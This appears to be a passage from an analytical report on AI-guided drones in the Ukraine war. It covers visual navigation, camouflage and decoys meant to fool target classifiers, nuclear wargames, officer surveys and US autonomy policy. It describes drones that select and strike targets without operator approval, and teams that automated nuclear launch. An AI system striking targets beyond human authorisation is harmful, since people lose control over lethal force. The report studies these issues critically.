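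Drones can navigate visually instead of by satellite, by matching the ground to stored images or by tracking how features move across the camera's view to calculate how far they have travelled. The American company Skydio turned to visual navigation after its X2 drone, which used fixed radio frequencies, did badly against Russian jamming. The failure damaged the company's reputation in Ukraine and lost it sales. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to the country between 2022 and 2024. The company's next model, the X10D, resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. At first its visual navigation worked only below 30 metres, because the camera could not pick out enough features from higher up, but engineers raised the limit to 300 metres. CSIS reports that Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mostly for reconnaissance.

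With terminal guidance, the pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and hands control to software, which follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with small jammers that reach 200–300 metres, but the software can lock on from further away. At 20 metres a second, the drone takes 10–15 seconds to cross the jammed zone. If the pilot loses the link at the edge of the zone, momentum might still carry the drone into a parked truck. But a truck driving at 36 km/h would move 100–150 metres in that time, so the drone must be able to keep steering to hit it.

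This method fails if the drone loses its link before the pilot has marked a target. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. Another, which had tested image recognition for almost two years, called it "raw" in May 2025 and said FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS, by contrast, had given an average distance of one kilometre in combat. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet, a larger Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, apparently without anyone having tried to deceive it.

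### From June 2025 to December 2026

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used drones with AI at scale. Ukraine had started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Most of these systems could follow a target but not choose one. The institute mentioned a Russian exception, a drone that reportedly selected its own targets and could strike without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests.

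The judgement about scale is now out of date. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that costs a reported $6,000, to attack trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. It launched more than 10,000 of them in the three months to early September, according to 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026). That is about 110 a day, and roughly $60 million in total. The Hornet is still a small part of the war. The mid-November issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reports that Ukraine set aside about €30 billion in 2026 for nine million drones. A full year of Hornet launches at the summer's rate would be less than 0.5% of that number, although other models carry similar software.

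The Hornet's software may flag possible targets, but an operator picks the one the drone attacks. Some experts think it could also select and attack targets without an operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian organisation that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. If so, the Pentagon would class the Hornet as semi-autonomous in normal use. A Russian drone designer quoted in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) argued that the Hornet has no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognising objects. The designer may have wanted to play down an enemy weapon, but the description is compatible with Brave1's, and a drone can find a truck on a road without being able to reason.

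Russia appears to have gone further in letting drones choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. An analysis of the wreckage found that the drone had selected the target itself, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Wreckage is better evidence than marketing material, though it usually reveals more about what a drone could do than about what it did on its last flight. On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. The 5 December issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

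In May 2025 Ukraine announced "mother drones" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and attack autonomously. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that such carriers had faded away there by September 2026.

Analysts disagree about how much all this has changed. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, describes "a battle fought at machine speed". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War was more cautious in 2026, crediting Ukraine with only "a marginal upper hand" in technology and drone innovation (quoted in *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics*). Performance figures remain scarce. The best-known one for a recent drone is a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the terminal guidance of the Bumblebee quadcopter, which is made by a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. That figure comes from a sales pamphlet described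 by DroneXL (2026).

### Jamming and its rivals as explanations

Jamming was one reason for the shift. The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine pursued image recognition because Russian jamming and signal detection were stopping drones from reaching their targets. But autonomy also solves several problems that would exist without jamming.

One reason to adopt autonomy is a shortage of skilled pilots. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its basic course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, whereas soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in between half an hour and a day. CSIS's interviewees put the success rate of ordinary FPV missions at 10–15% and that of highly skilled pilots at 30–50%. On those figures, skill at least doubles the hit rate, a larger gain than Jajcay's team would have got from immunity to jamming. The comparison is rough, because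 good pilots are probably also better at avoiding jammers.

Even without jamming, a drone that descends behind a hill or a building loses contact with a pilot ten kilometres away. Jajcay considered the unreliable link the greatest obstacle. CSIS reports that the pilot's picture can also lag by two to three seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 33–50 metres. Self-guided drones are also cheaper per target if they hit more often, and one operator can supervise several at once.

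Autonomy could not have spread without cheap electronics. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 components that support AI in captured Russian drones and other unmanned systems. Most were ordinary commercial parts, and 57% of the processors came from American firms.

Both armies adopted fibre-optic cable on a large scale before they did the same with AI. Cable solves the problems of jamming and loss of signal behind hills, but it makes flying harder and does not ease a shortage of pilots. This suggests that at short range the unreliable link was a more urgent problem than the pilot shortage, and that both armies would willingly keep a human pilot if the link held.

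The Hornet is harder to explain by jamming alone. It flies four times as far as the longest cable reported in 2025, so its operators need a satellite link, relays or a drone that can operate on its own. A satellite link can fail without enemy interference. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, an American satellite service, covered Ukrainian territory and areas along the front. After three days, every mission that depended on the service had reportedly failed. An army whose connection depends on a foreign company therefore has reason to want autonomy even when the enemy's jammers are weak.

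Jamming therefore probably explains why work on self-guided drones became urgent in 2023, while range, labour and cost better explain their growth in 2026. Self-guided drones can still be shot down. Only about 10% of Ukrainian drones reach their targets in attacks on well-defended sites deep in Russia, according to a RUSI study summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

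### Tyres on bombers

When drones and missiles steer using cameras, the enemy has a reason to change how its equipment and bases look. Around August 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of parked bombers. Some long-range missiles compare their camera view with a stored picture of the target, and the tyres break up the outline that the software uses to find a match. Russia also painted the shapes of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to attract missiles to empty concrete, and shaded the hulls of warships in Crimea to disguise their silhouettes.

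In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. The remark is good evidence of that purpose, but Moore was speaking about models in general and did not describe a missile that had missed a bomber because of tyres.

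### Zebra trucks

In late May 2026, as the Hornet campaign grew, photographs posted online showed Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with bold white stripes painted over their dark green bodies and wheels. Others had a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The stripes resemble the dazzle camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The paint on the trucks was presumably meant to stop software from recognising them as trucks.

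Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas, thinks painting stripes on Russian trucks can fool Ukraine's classifier for a while. The stripes make the trucks look different from the images it was trained on. But any one pattern has "a brief shelf life", Humphreys told RFE/RL, because Ukraine can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which Russia can change the paint. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy also expected the patterns to affect a detector that had never seen them. He said engineers deliberately keep military classifiers narrow, so that a model trained to recognize army buses does not also flag school buses. That narrowness also makes the classifiers more likely to be fooled by unusual paint.

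Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, disagrees. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos," he said on 3 June, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He insisted that the paint would not hinder Ukrainian strikes at all. Brave1's spokesman took a position between the two, saying that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting to it. Ukraine presumably keeps adapting because it sees some effect from the camouflage, or at least fears one.

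No public data on hit rates shows whether the stripes work. Measuring their effect would require comparing how often drones found and hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Videos of burning striped trucks can't provide this comparison because they leave out the trucks that the software overlooked. Kolesnyk also had an obvious reason to sound confident on army television. Humphreys and De Cubber based their reasoning on how classifiers generally behave, not on tests of the Hornet.

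Both sides could be largely right, because people and software share the work of finding trucks. A person sees a striped truck at once, and the paint makes it more conspicuous. In an invented example, the software flags 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and the operator notices half of the trucks the software misses. The drones then find 90% of the plain trucks and 70% of the striped ones. If the operator is watching several drones and notices only a tenth of what the software misses, the figures fall to 82% and 46%. Paint might therefore make little difference to a unit whose operators watch every video feed closely, but it would become more useful as armies reduce the human role.

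The paint's effect also depends on the sensor. An infrared camera may pick up little difference between white and green paint, especially at longer wavelengths. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Newdick adds that paint is more likely to help while a drone is searching than after it has locked on. The stripes could also backfire, because nothing else on the roads looks like a zebra truck and engineers could train drones to look for them.

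### Retraining in the field

Each step in Humphreys's cycle takes time. Ukraine has to notice the new pattern, collect and label pictures of it, retrain the model, check that the model still recognises ordinary trucks, and load the new version onto drones. Noticing the pattern was easy in this case because photographs of the trucks spread online within days.

Ukraine is well placed for the remaining steps. War Room (2025) reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Ukrainian companies also prefer small models trained on small sets of images, partly because these are quick to retrain. CSIS found that engineers frequently update their models to counter decoys and camouflage. It also reports that the software can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but CSIS relied heavily on interviews with developers and gives no detection rates.

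The value of paint depends on how fast each side adapts. If Ukraine needs two weeks to retrain its model and Russia changes its pattern every eight weeks, the paint works about a quarter of the time. If Russia repaints every two weeks, the paint could work all the time, but repainting thousands of trucks that often would take a lot of work. Copying a new model onto drones takes almost no work by comparison, although drones already in storage at the front may keep the old version.

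Two things could break the cycle in Ukraine's favour. A retrained model can retain what it learned about earlier patterns, so Russia may not be able to reuse them. Engineers could also prepare a model for new paint patterns by training it on many random ones in advance, as Wang and colleagues did with civilian cars. But the possible patterns are endless, and Moore warned that programmers could spend a huge amount of time on each one for very little gain.

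Russia needs battlefield data for its own models and may be accepting losses to get it. In late 2026 it sent dozens of jet-powered attack drones against Ukraine by day, although they are more effective at night. According to Kryzhanivska, analysts believe Russia was using the daytime flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If they are right, the need to retrain already affects when Russia attacks.

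### Mannequins, dummy launchers and a false radio call

*Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Russian troops were placing mannequins in trenches. AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, but a tired drone pilot could too.

Other Russian dummies seem meant to fool people. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a fake Kozerog, a mobile launcher, standing in plain view. According to the brigade's spokesman, Russian troops often put their real firing positions close to such dummies. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the weapon and may find the dummy first. In another case, Russian troops disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian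 Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes both cases. Ukraine can report only the dummies it has recognized, so these cases don't show how many succeed.

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recounts a deception that worked, though on people. At Pokrovsk in January 2025, Ukrainian commanders did not know whether Russians had taken one of their trenches. Maurin made a radio call pretending to be inside it, knowing that Russian troops were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The Ukrainians learned from this who held the trench.

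Maurin, who now runs a company that develops decoys, argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. Despite this commercial interest, Maurin calls the effect of decoys on AI "my proposal, not an observed result".

### The price of a decoy drone

The effect of decoys is easier to calculate in the air. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukrainian cities, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a lens that strengthens its radar echo until it resembles that of the Shahed, Russia's standard long-range attack drone. According to media reports cited by Maurin, decoys have made up half of the drones in these attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's Sting, a drone built to destroy other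 drones, costs $2,500.

The table assumes a decoy price of $10,000 and, for the two missiles, prices within Maurin's range.

| What the defender uses on one decoy | Defender's cost | Cost per dollar of decoy |
|---|---|---|
| One $2 million missile | $2,000,000 | $200 |
| One $500,000 missile | $500,000 | $50 |
| Four Stings | $10,000 | $1 |
| Two Stings | $5,000 | $0.50 |
| One Sting | $2,500 | $0.25 |

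Russia thus spends far less than the defender when a decoy draws a missile, but more when it draws only a single Sting. If each Sting succeeds with probability *p*, the defender needs 1/*p* of them on average, so the two sides spend equally when *p* is 25%. If a decoy actually costs only $5,000, Stings have to succeed half the time for spending to be equal. A lower true decoy price improves the exchange for Russia in every row.

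Cheap interceptors also make it less important to recognise a decoy. Suppose that an interceptor always hits, costs *c*, and is aimed at an object that has a probability *a* of being armed. An armed drone that gets through does damage worth *L*. Shooting is worthwhile when

*aL* > *c*.

If half the drones are decoys, a $500,000 missile is worth firing only if a real drone would do more than $1 million of damage, so a defender with nothing else has to work out which drones are real. A Sting is worth using if a real drone would do more than $5,000 of damage. Even if nine in ten drones were decoys, that threshold would rise only to $25,000. An armed drone would do more damage than that to almost any target worth attacking, so a defender with Stings can shoot at every drone.

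In a raid of 200 drones, half of them decoys, firing a $500,000 missile at each decoy would waste $50 million. Using one Sting interceptor per decoy would waste $250,000, while Russia would have spent up to $1 million on the decoys. Ukraine therefore responded to the decoys with a cheaper interceptor rather than a better classifier. It also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

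Maurin counts a deception as profitable if the enemy spends more than the deceiver, or if the deceiver gains freedom of action. Decoys that lose money against Stings might still gain the attacker freedom of action, because a crew chasing a decoy is not available to intercept an armed drone that follows a minute later.

The calculation also applies only to drones that a Sting can catch. The jet-powered Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026). *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones launched by Russia in November 2026, about 44% of them jet-powered. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in early December that its forces were shooting down 80% of the jets, but called even the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation", according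 to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). If Ukraine needs expensive missiles for many of those kills, decoys that imitate jets would be profitable again. A slow foam or wooden drone could not imitate a jet convincingly because radar would reveal its speed, and a decoy with a jet engine would presumably cost Russia much more.

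## Wargames and surveys: how decision-makers respond to a known weakness

Jamming, range and a shortage of pilots all pushed Ukraine towards self-guided drones, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of jamming. In a wargame, researchers can isolate the effect of a known weakness by running the game many times and telling only some players that their systems have one. The most useful study of this kind is about nuclear command. Surveys of soldiers and the public are closer to the subject of battlefield AI, but they mostly cover errors in general and not those caused by an enemy.

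### A nuclear crisis with a known flaw

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

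The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a way of hacking the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably prevent it from launching. The second had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. The third had both, and the fourth had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used almost identical wording, including a warning that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

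| What the team had | Teams | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 27 | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 29 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 29 | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 97 teams played the second.

No team's written plan gave fear about the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons, although many scholars had feared that a government that doubted its ability to retaliate would strike first, before it lost the chance. In the teams with only a vulnerability, 60% of players said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Some held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. As one put it, "we didn't think we'd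 be able to with their cyber exploit".

The evidence that exploits emboldened teams is stronger than the evidence that vulnerabilities restrained them. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons were among the half that had an exploit. If exploits had made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less certain, because those percentages work out at about five teams and three (one short of the total of nine). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, more than a quarter of the time.

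Teams with only a vulnerability also behaved much like teams with neither. No team in either group used nuclear weapons, and in the first scenario the two groups went on alert equally often. In the second scenario, the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely of all to go on alert, which is consistent with restraint. The other evidence for restraint comes mainly from the players' own explanations.

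Players trusted their exploit more than they feared their vulnerability, although the descriptions of the two matched. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of the teams with both. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although the researchers had told them it was unclear how. If governments think the same way about battlefield AI, they will overrate their ability to fool the enemy's weapons and underrate the enemy's ability to fool theirs. This bias also matters for theories of deterrence by secret exploits.

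### Handing over the decision to launch

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" responded to the vulnerability by letting lower-level commanders decide to launch, or by automating the launch. They do not say how many, though they do report that 43 teams described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces in their plans for the second scenario.

They quote plans from four vulnerable teams. One wanted "dead hand orders", meaning orders to retaliate even if the leadership could no longer command. Another would disable part of its command system "to bring to an autonomous level". A third authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to warn the neighbour. The fourth would "announce" that every nuclear site could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The team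 itself put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff.

Four of the 59 teams with a vulnerability is a share of at least 7%. A larger gap in the evidence is that there is no figure for teams without a vulnerability. A neighbour that threatens to strike first gives every team a reason to delegate, so we can't tell from the quoted plans how much the vulnerability added.

Delegation also differs from automation because a local commander with authority to launch is still a person who may notice that something is wrong. On the battlefield, delegation would resemble letting a drone pilot attack without asking headquarters, while automation would resemble letting the drone pick its own target. At least two of the four teams seem to have chosen delegation.

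Both responses make sense given the flaw the researchers invented, a hack that cut the connection between leaders and weapons. A weapon that can act without that connection is immune to such a hack. Drone makers in Ukraine reasoned the same way when they responded to jamming. The game somewhat supports the idea that a vulnerable link leads to more autonomy, and its players had no product to sell, unlike many of the people who provide figures on Ukrainian drones.

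Deception is a different problem because automating the launch would make the danger worse if an enemy could plant a false warning of attack. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that attacks on people's trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation, but the 2023 game did not test this. On the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider described the connection between AI and such attacks as a subject for the next paper.

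In the same interview, Schneider recalled watching for a North Korean attack as a junior officer in the early 2000s. When an alarming track appeared on the screen, a more experienced colleague knew that only a few sensors were working at that hour and knew how they tended to malfunction, so Schneider could ignore the track and still trust the rest of the picture. With today's many sensors, Schneider expects to "either believe everything" or believe nothing. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the more sensors a system combines, the harder it is for a person to work out which one an enemy has fooled.

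### Why nuclear command is an imperfect stand-in

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, while a drone that attacks a decoy usually wastes one drone. Players therefore had a much stronger reason than drone buyers to keep people in charge, and it is striking that any of them gave up control. But a team may announce automatic nuclear retaliation in the hope of discouraging a first strike, and buyers of drones that steer themselves after losing their radio link have no closely similar motive.

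The researchers deliberately made the flaw severe and offered no way to repair it. Real armed forces usually have more options. Ukraine and Russia, for example, could switch to fibre-optic cable. Players also made their choices in a three-hour exercise set during a crisis rather than in peacetime. They faced no live opponent, so nobody saw an automated system fail.

A newer game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution is closer to battlefield AI, although the only account of it used here is a journalist's, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The reporter played a Chinese military leader in a crisis over Taiwan. Players had to decide whether to switch on a system that could coordinate the defences of all Chinese ships in the area. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group switched it on only in a mode that required a person to give the final order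 to fire, and kept it in that mode as the crisis worsened. The game's script still had the system malfunction and kill American personnel.

In one game, players knew that an enemy could cut a communications link, and some of them removed people from the decision. In the other, players knew that the machine sometimes made mistakes, and they kept people involved. The games differ in too many other ways to prove that the type of weakness caused the difference, but both responses fit the trade-off in which keeping a human check means depending on a link.

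Such games need many players, and experienced officials are hard to recruit, so researchers have tried using language models as substitutes. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams in a crisis between the United States and China. The experts' and simulated teams' responses broadly agreed, but the simulated teams behaved much the same whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A simulation that misses such a difference is unlikely to show how cautious officials and confident ones would differ in responding to the same flaw.

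### The Atlantic Council's workshop

For Kunertova's March 2026 study, the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, held a closed workshop in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Policy experts and academics tested assumptions the project had drawn from documents and interviews. They met under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

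The participants considered an imaginary mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked responses by how much each might escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to explode a nuclear weapon over its own territory to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse.

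Electronic warfare includes jamming, which self-guided drones can partly resist. If NATO's jammers failed, its next military options would be ones the participants considered more escalatory. An attacker who expected NATO to follow this ranking would have another reason to buy drones that need no radio link.

Kunertova judges, based on the whole project and not only the workshop, that people are more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computers. The reasons include deceptive emails, biased thinking and the loss of skills as people hand tasks to machines. These weaknesses are real, but there is no common scale for comparing them with technical ones. An officer who opens a malicious email and a classifier that mistakes a decoy for a tank fail in different ways, and the rate of one failure is little help in estimating the rate of the other.

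An off-the-record workshop can show which responses experts take seriously and what worries them, and people may speak more frankly when nobody can quote them by name. But outsiders can't check how far a participant's employer or past work shaped an answer, and one group's ranking can't show how NATO governments would act under attack. Kunertova also concludes that escalation depends on casualties and damage, not on whether a weapon uses AI. Testing that would require a second group to respond to the same attack, but with piloted drones.

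Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate some command authority in advance for situations that leave little time to decide. Schneider and colleagues treat delegation as a danger, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to because the warning is about nuclear launch, where a mistake would do far more harm than a delay would in most conventional fighting.

### What officers say they would trust

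Surveys can reach more people than wargames, but respondents seem to pay less attention. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with a survey based on the same scenario, 97.5% of the players and 73% of the survey respondents answered questions about the scenario correctly. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues that people in wargames also behave more as they would in real life. Better comprehension is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

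In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, which let Lushenko estimate each feature's effect separately. The answers are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

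| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Full autonomy lowered trust by only about a third of a step. Combining it with strikes lowered trust by a further 0.12. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always reassure them. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect.

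Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the descriptions covered technology for tasks such as strikes, intelligence collection and protection. The results may therefore reflect trust in weapons more than trust in an AI adviser to a president. Lushenko also cites a 2023 study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, which found that misidentified targets reduced Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons more than other kinds of error did.

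In Lushenko's survey, the technology's precision was fixed, and an enemy could not reduce it with decoys. One officer did write that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed "counters to it". On average, though, trust did not depend on whether allies or adversaries used the same technology.

Low trust does not necessarily prevent adoption. In an earlier article, Lushenko (2023) argues that American officers may endorse using military AI even when they do not trust it. Officers may support a weapon because they expect the enemy to have one, or because their superiors want it. A survey of trust is therefore a better guide to how people will use a weapon than to whether their government will buy it.

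### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

An operator who checks a weapon's targets is a safeguard only if the operator notices when the machine is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After a cadet answered, an AI or a human analyst usually offered a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could change the answer.

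The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. They estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets got 77% of practice answers right and the public 52%, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so the gap may partly reflect growing familiarity with AI as well as military training.

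The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44–45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in about 44% of them, for a total of about 520 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

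People sometimes reject correct output from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, disregarded the identification.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Among the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Relying more on a well-tested system is usually sensible, but an enemy who learns to fool that system would benefit from the extra trust.

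Two features of the experiment probably make human checking look more reliable than it would be against an enemy's deception. Cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but a drone operator may see the software's label as soon as the target appears. The analysis of wrong advice also used only the easy rounds, in which cadets could check every identifying feature against a guide. A good decoy has the features of a real target, so an operator who checks them carefully may still accept the software's wrong label.

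None of these surveys isolates the effect of deception. Lushenko varied precision, and Kahn and colleagues varied whether the advice was right. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied autonomy in three experiments with the American public. To isolate deception, researchers could show two groups of officers the same weapon with the same error rate, and tell one group that fog caused the errors and the other that enemy decoys did. The second group would have good reason to trust the weapon less, because an enemy can choose when and where the errors happen.

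## Official documents and purchases: what armed forces say and what they buy

Officers sometimes approve weapons they don't trust, so a government's rules and purchases are a better guide to adoption than surveys. American rules require autonomous weapons to withstand deception, but the Pentagon is still building up the testing that those rules depend on. Its newest programmes are mainly meant to get drones into service faster. Chinese military writers treat susceptibility to deception as a weakness to exploit in an enemy's systems, though they also worry that their own commanders will trust AI too much.

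### The requirements in Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version seemed to be public by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. That text deals with enemy interference at every stage of a weapon's life.

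| Stage | Requirement | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" | How much resilience is enough |
| Testing | The weapon must work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures | Which countermeasures, and how many trials |
| Before fielding | Tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | How fast that is |
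| In service | The owner must watch for changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures | How to notice a target that the weapon overlooked |

The directive sets no numerical limits, so the officials who review a weapon decide how often a decoy may fool it. They are supposed to apply stricter standards to weapons whose errors would do more harm. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how strict the officials are.

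Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. The Phalanx gun seems to fit that description, so the review would not cover the kind of weapon that fired at chaff in 1991 and hit the *Missouri*. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests.

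Under one rule, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or get further instructions from an operator. A jammed weapon can't contact the operator, so it has to break off, and the jammer protects the target without fooling any sensor. Spoofing could be worse, because a weapon that relies on a counterfeit navigation signal may not detect that it has left the permitted area.

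The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude targeting software such as the Pentagon's Maven system, which helps people find targets. Yet Just Security points out that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon's flight. An enemy who misleads the software that proposes targets may not need to fool the weapon itself.

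Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision of the directive had made the approval process clearer without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. On that view, the directive mainly sets out what developers have to prove.

### How long a software update takes

The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming suits the war in Ukraine, where classifiers have to keep up with paint schemes meant to fool them. But the directive also requires testing of later changes to a weapon, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Retraining a model to recognise striped trucks would probably need these tests but no new senior review, provided the original approval anticipated camouflage.

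Those tests take time, which helps the deceiver. If the deceiver changes its paint pattern every eight weeks and retraining takes two, the paint works about a quarter of the time. Testing each update for a further four weeks would raise that to about three quarters. Skipping the tests would avoid the delay, but a hurried update might cause the model to mistake civilian lorries for army trucks.

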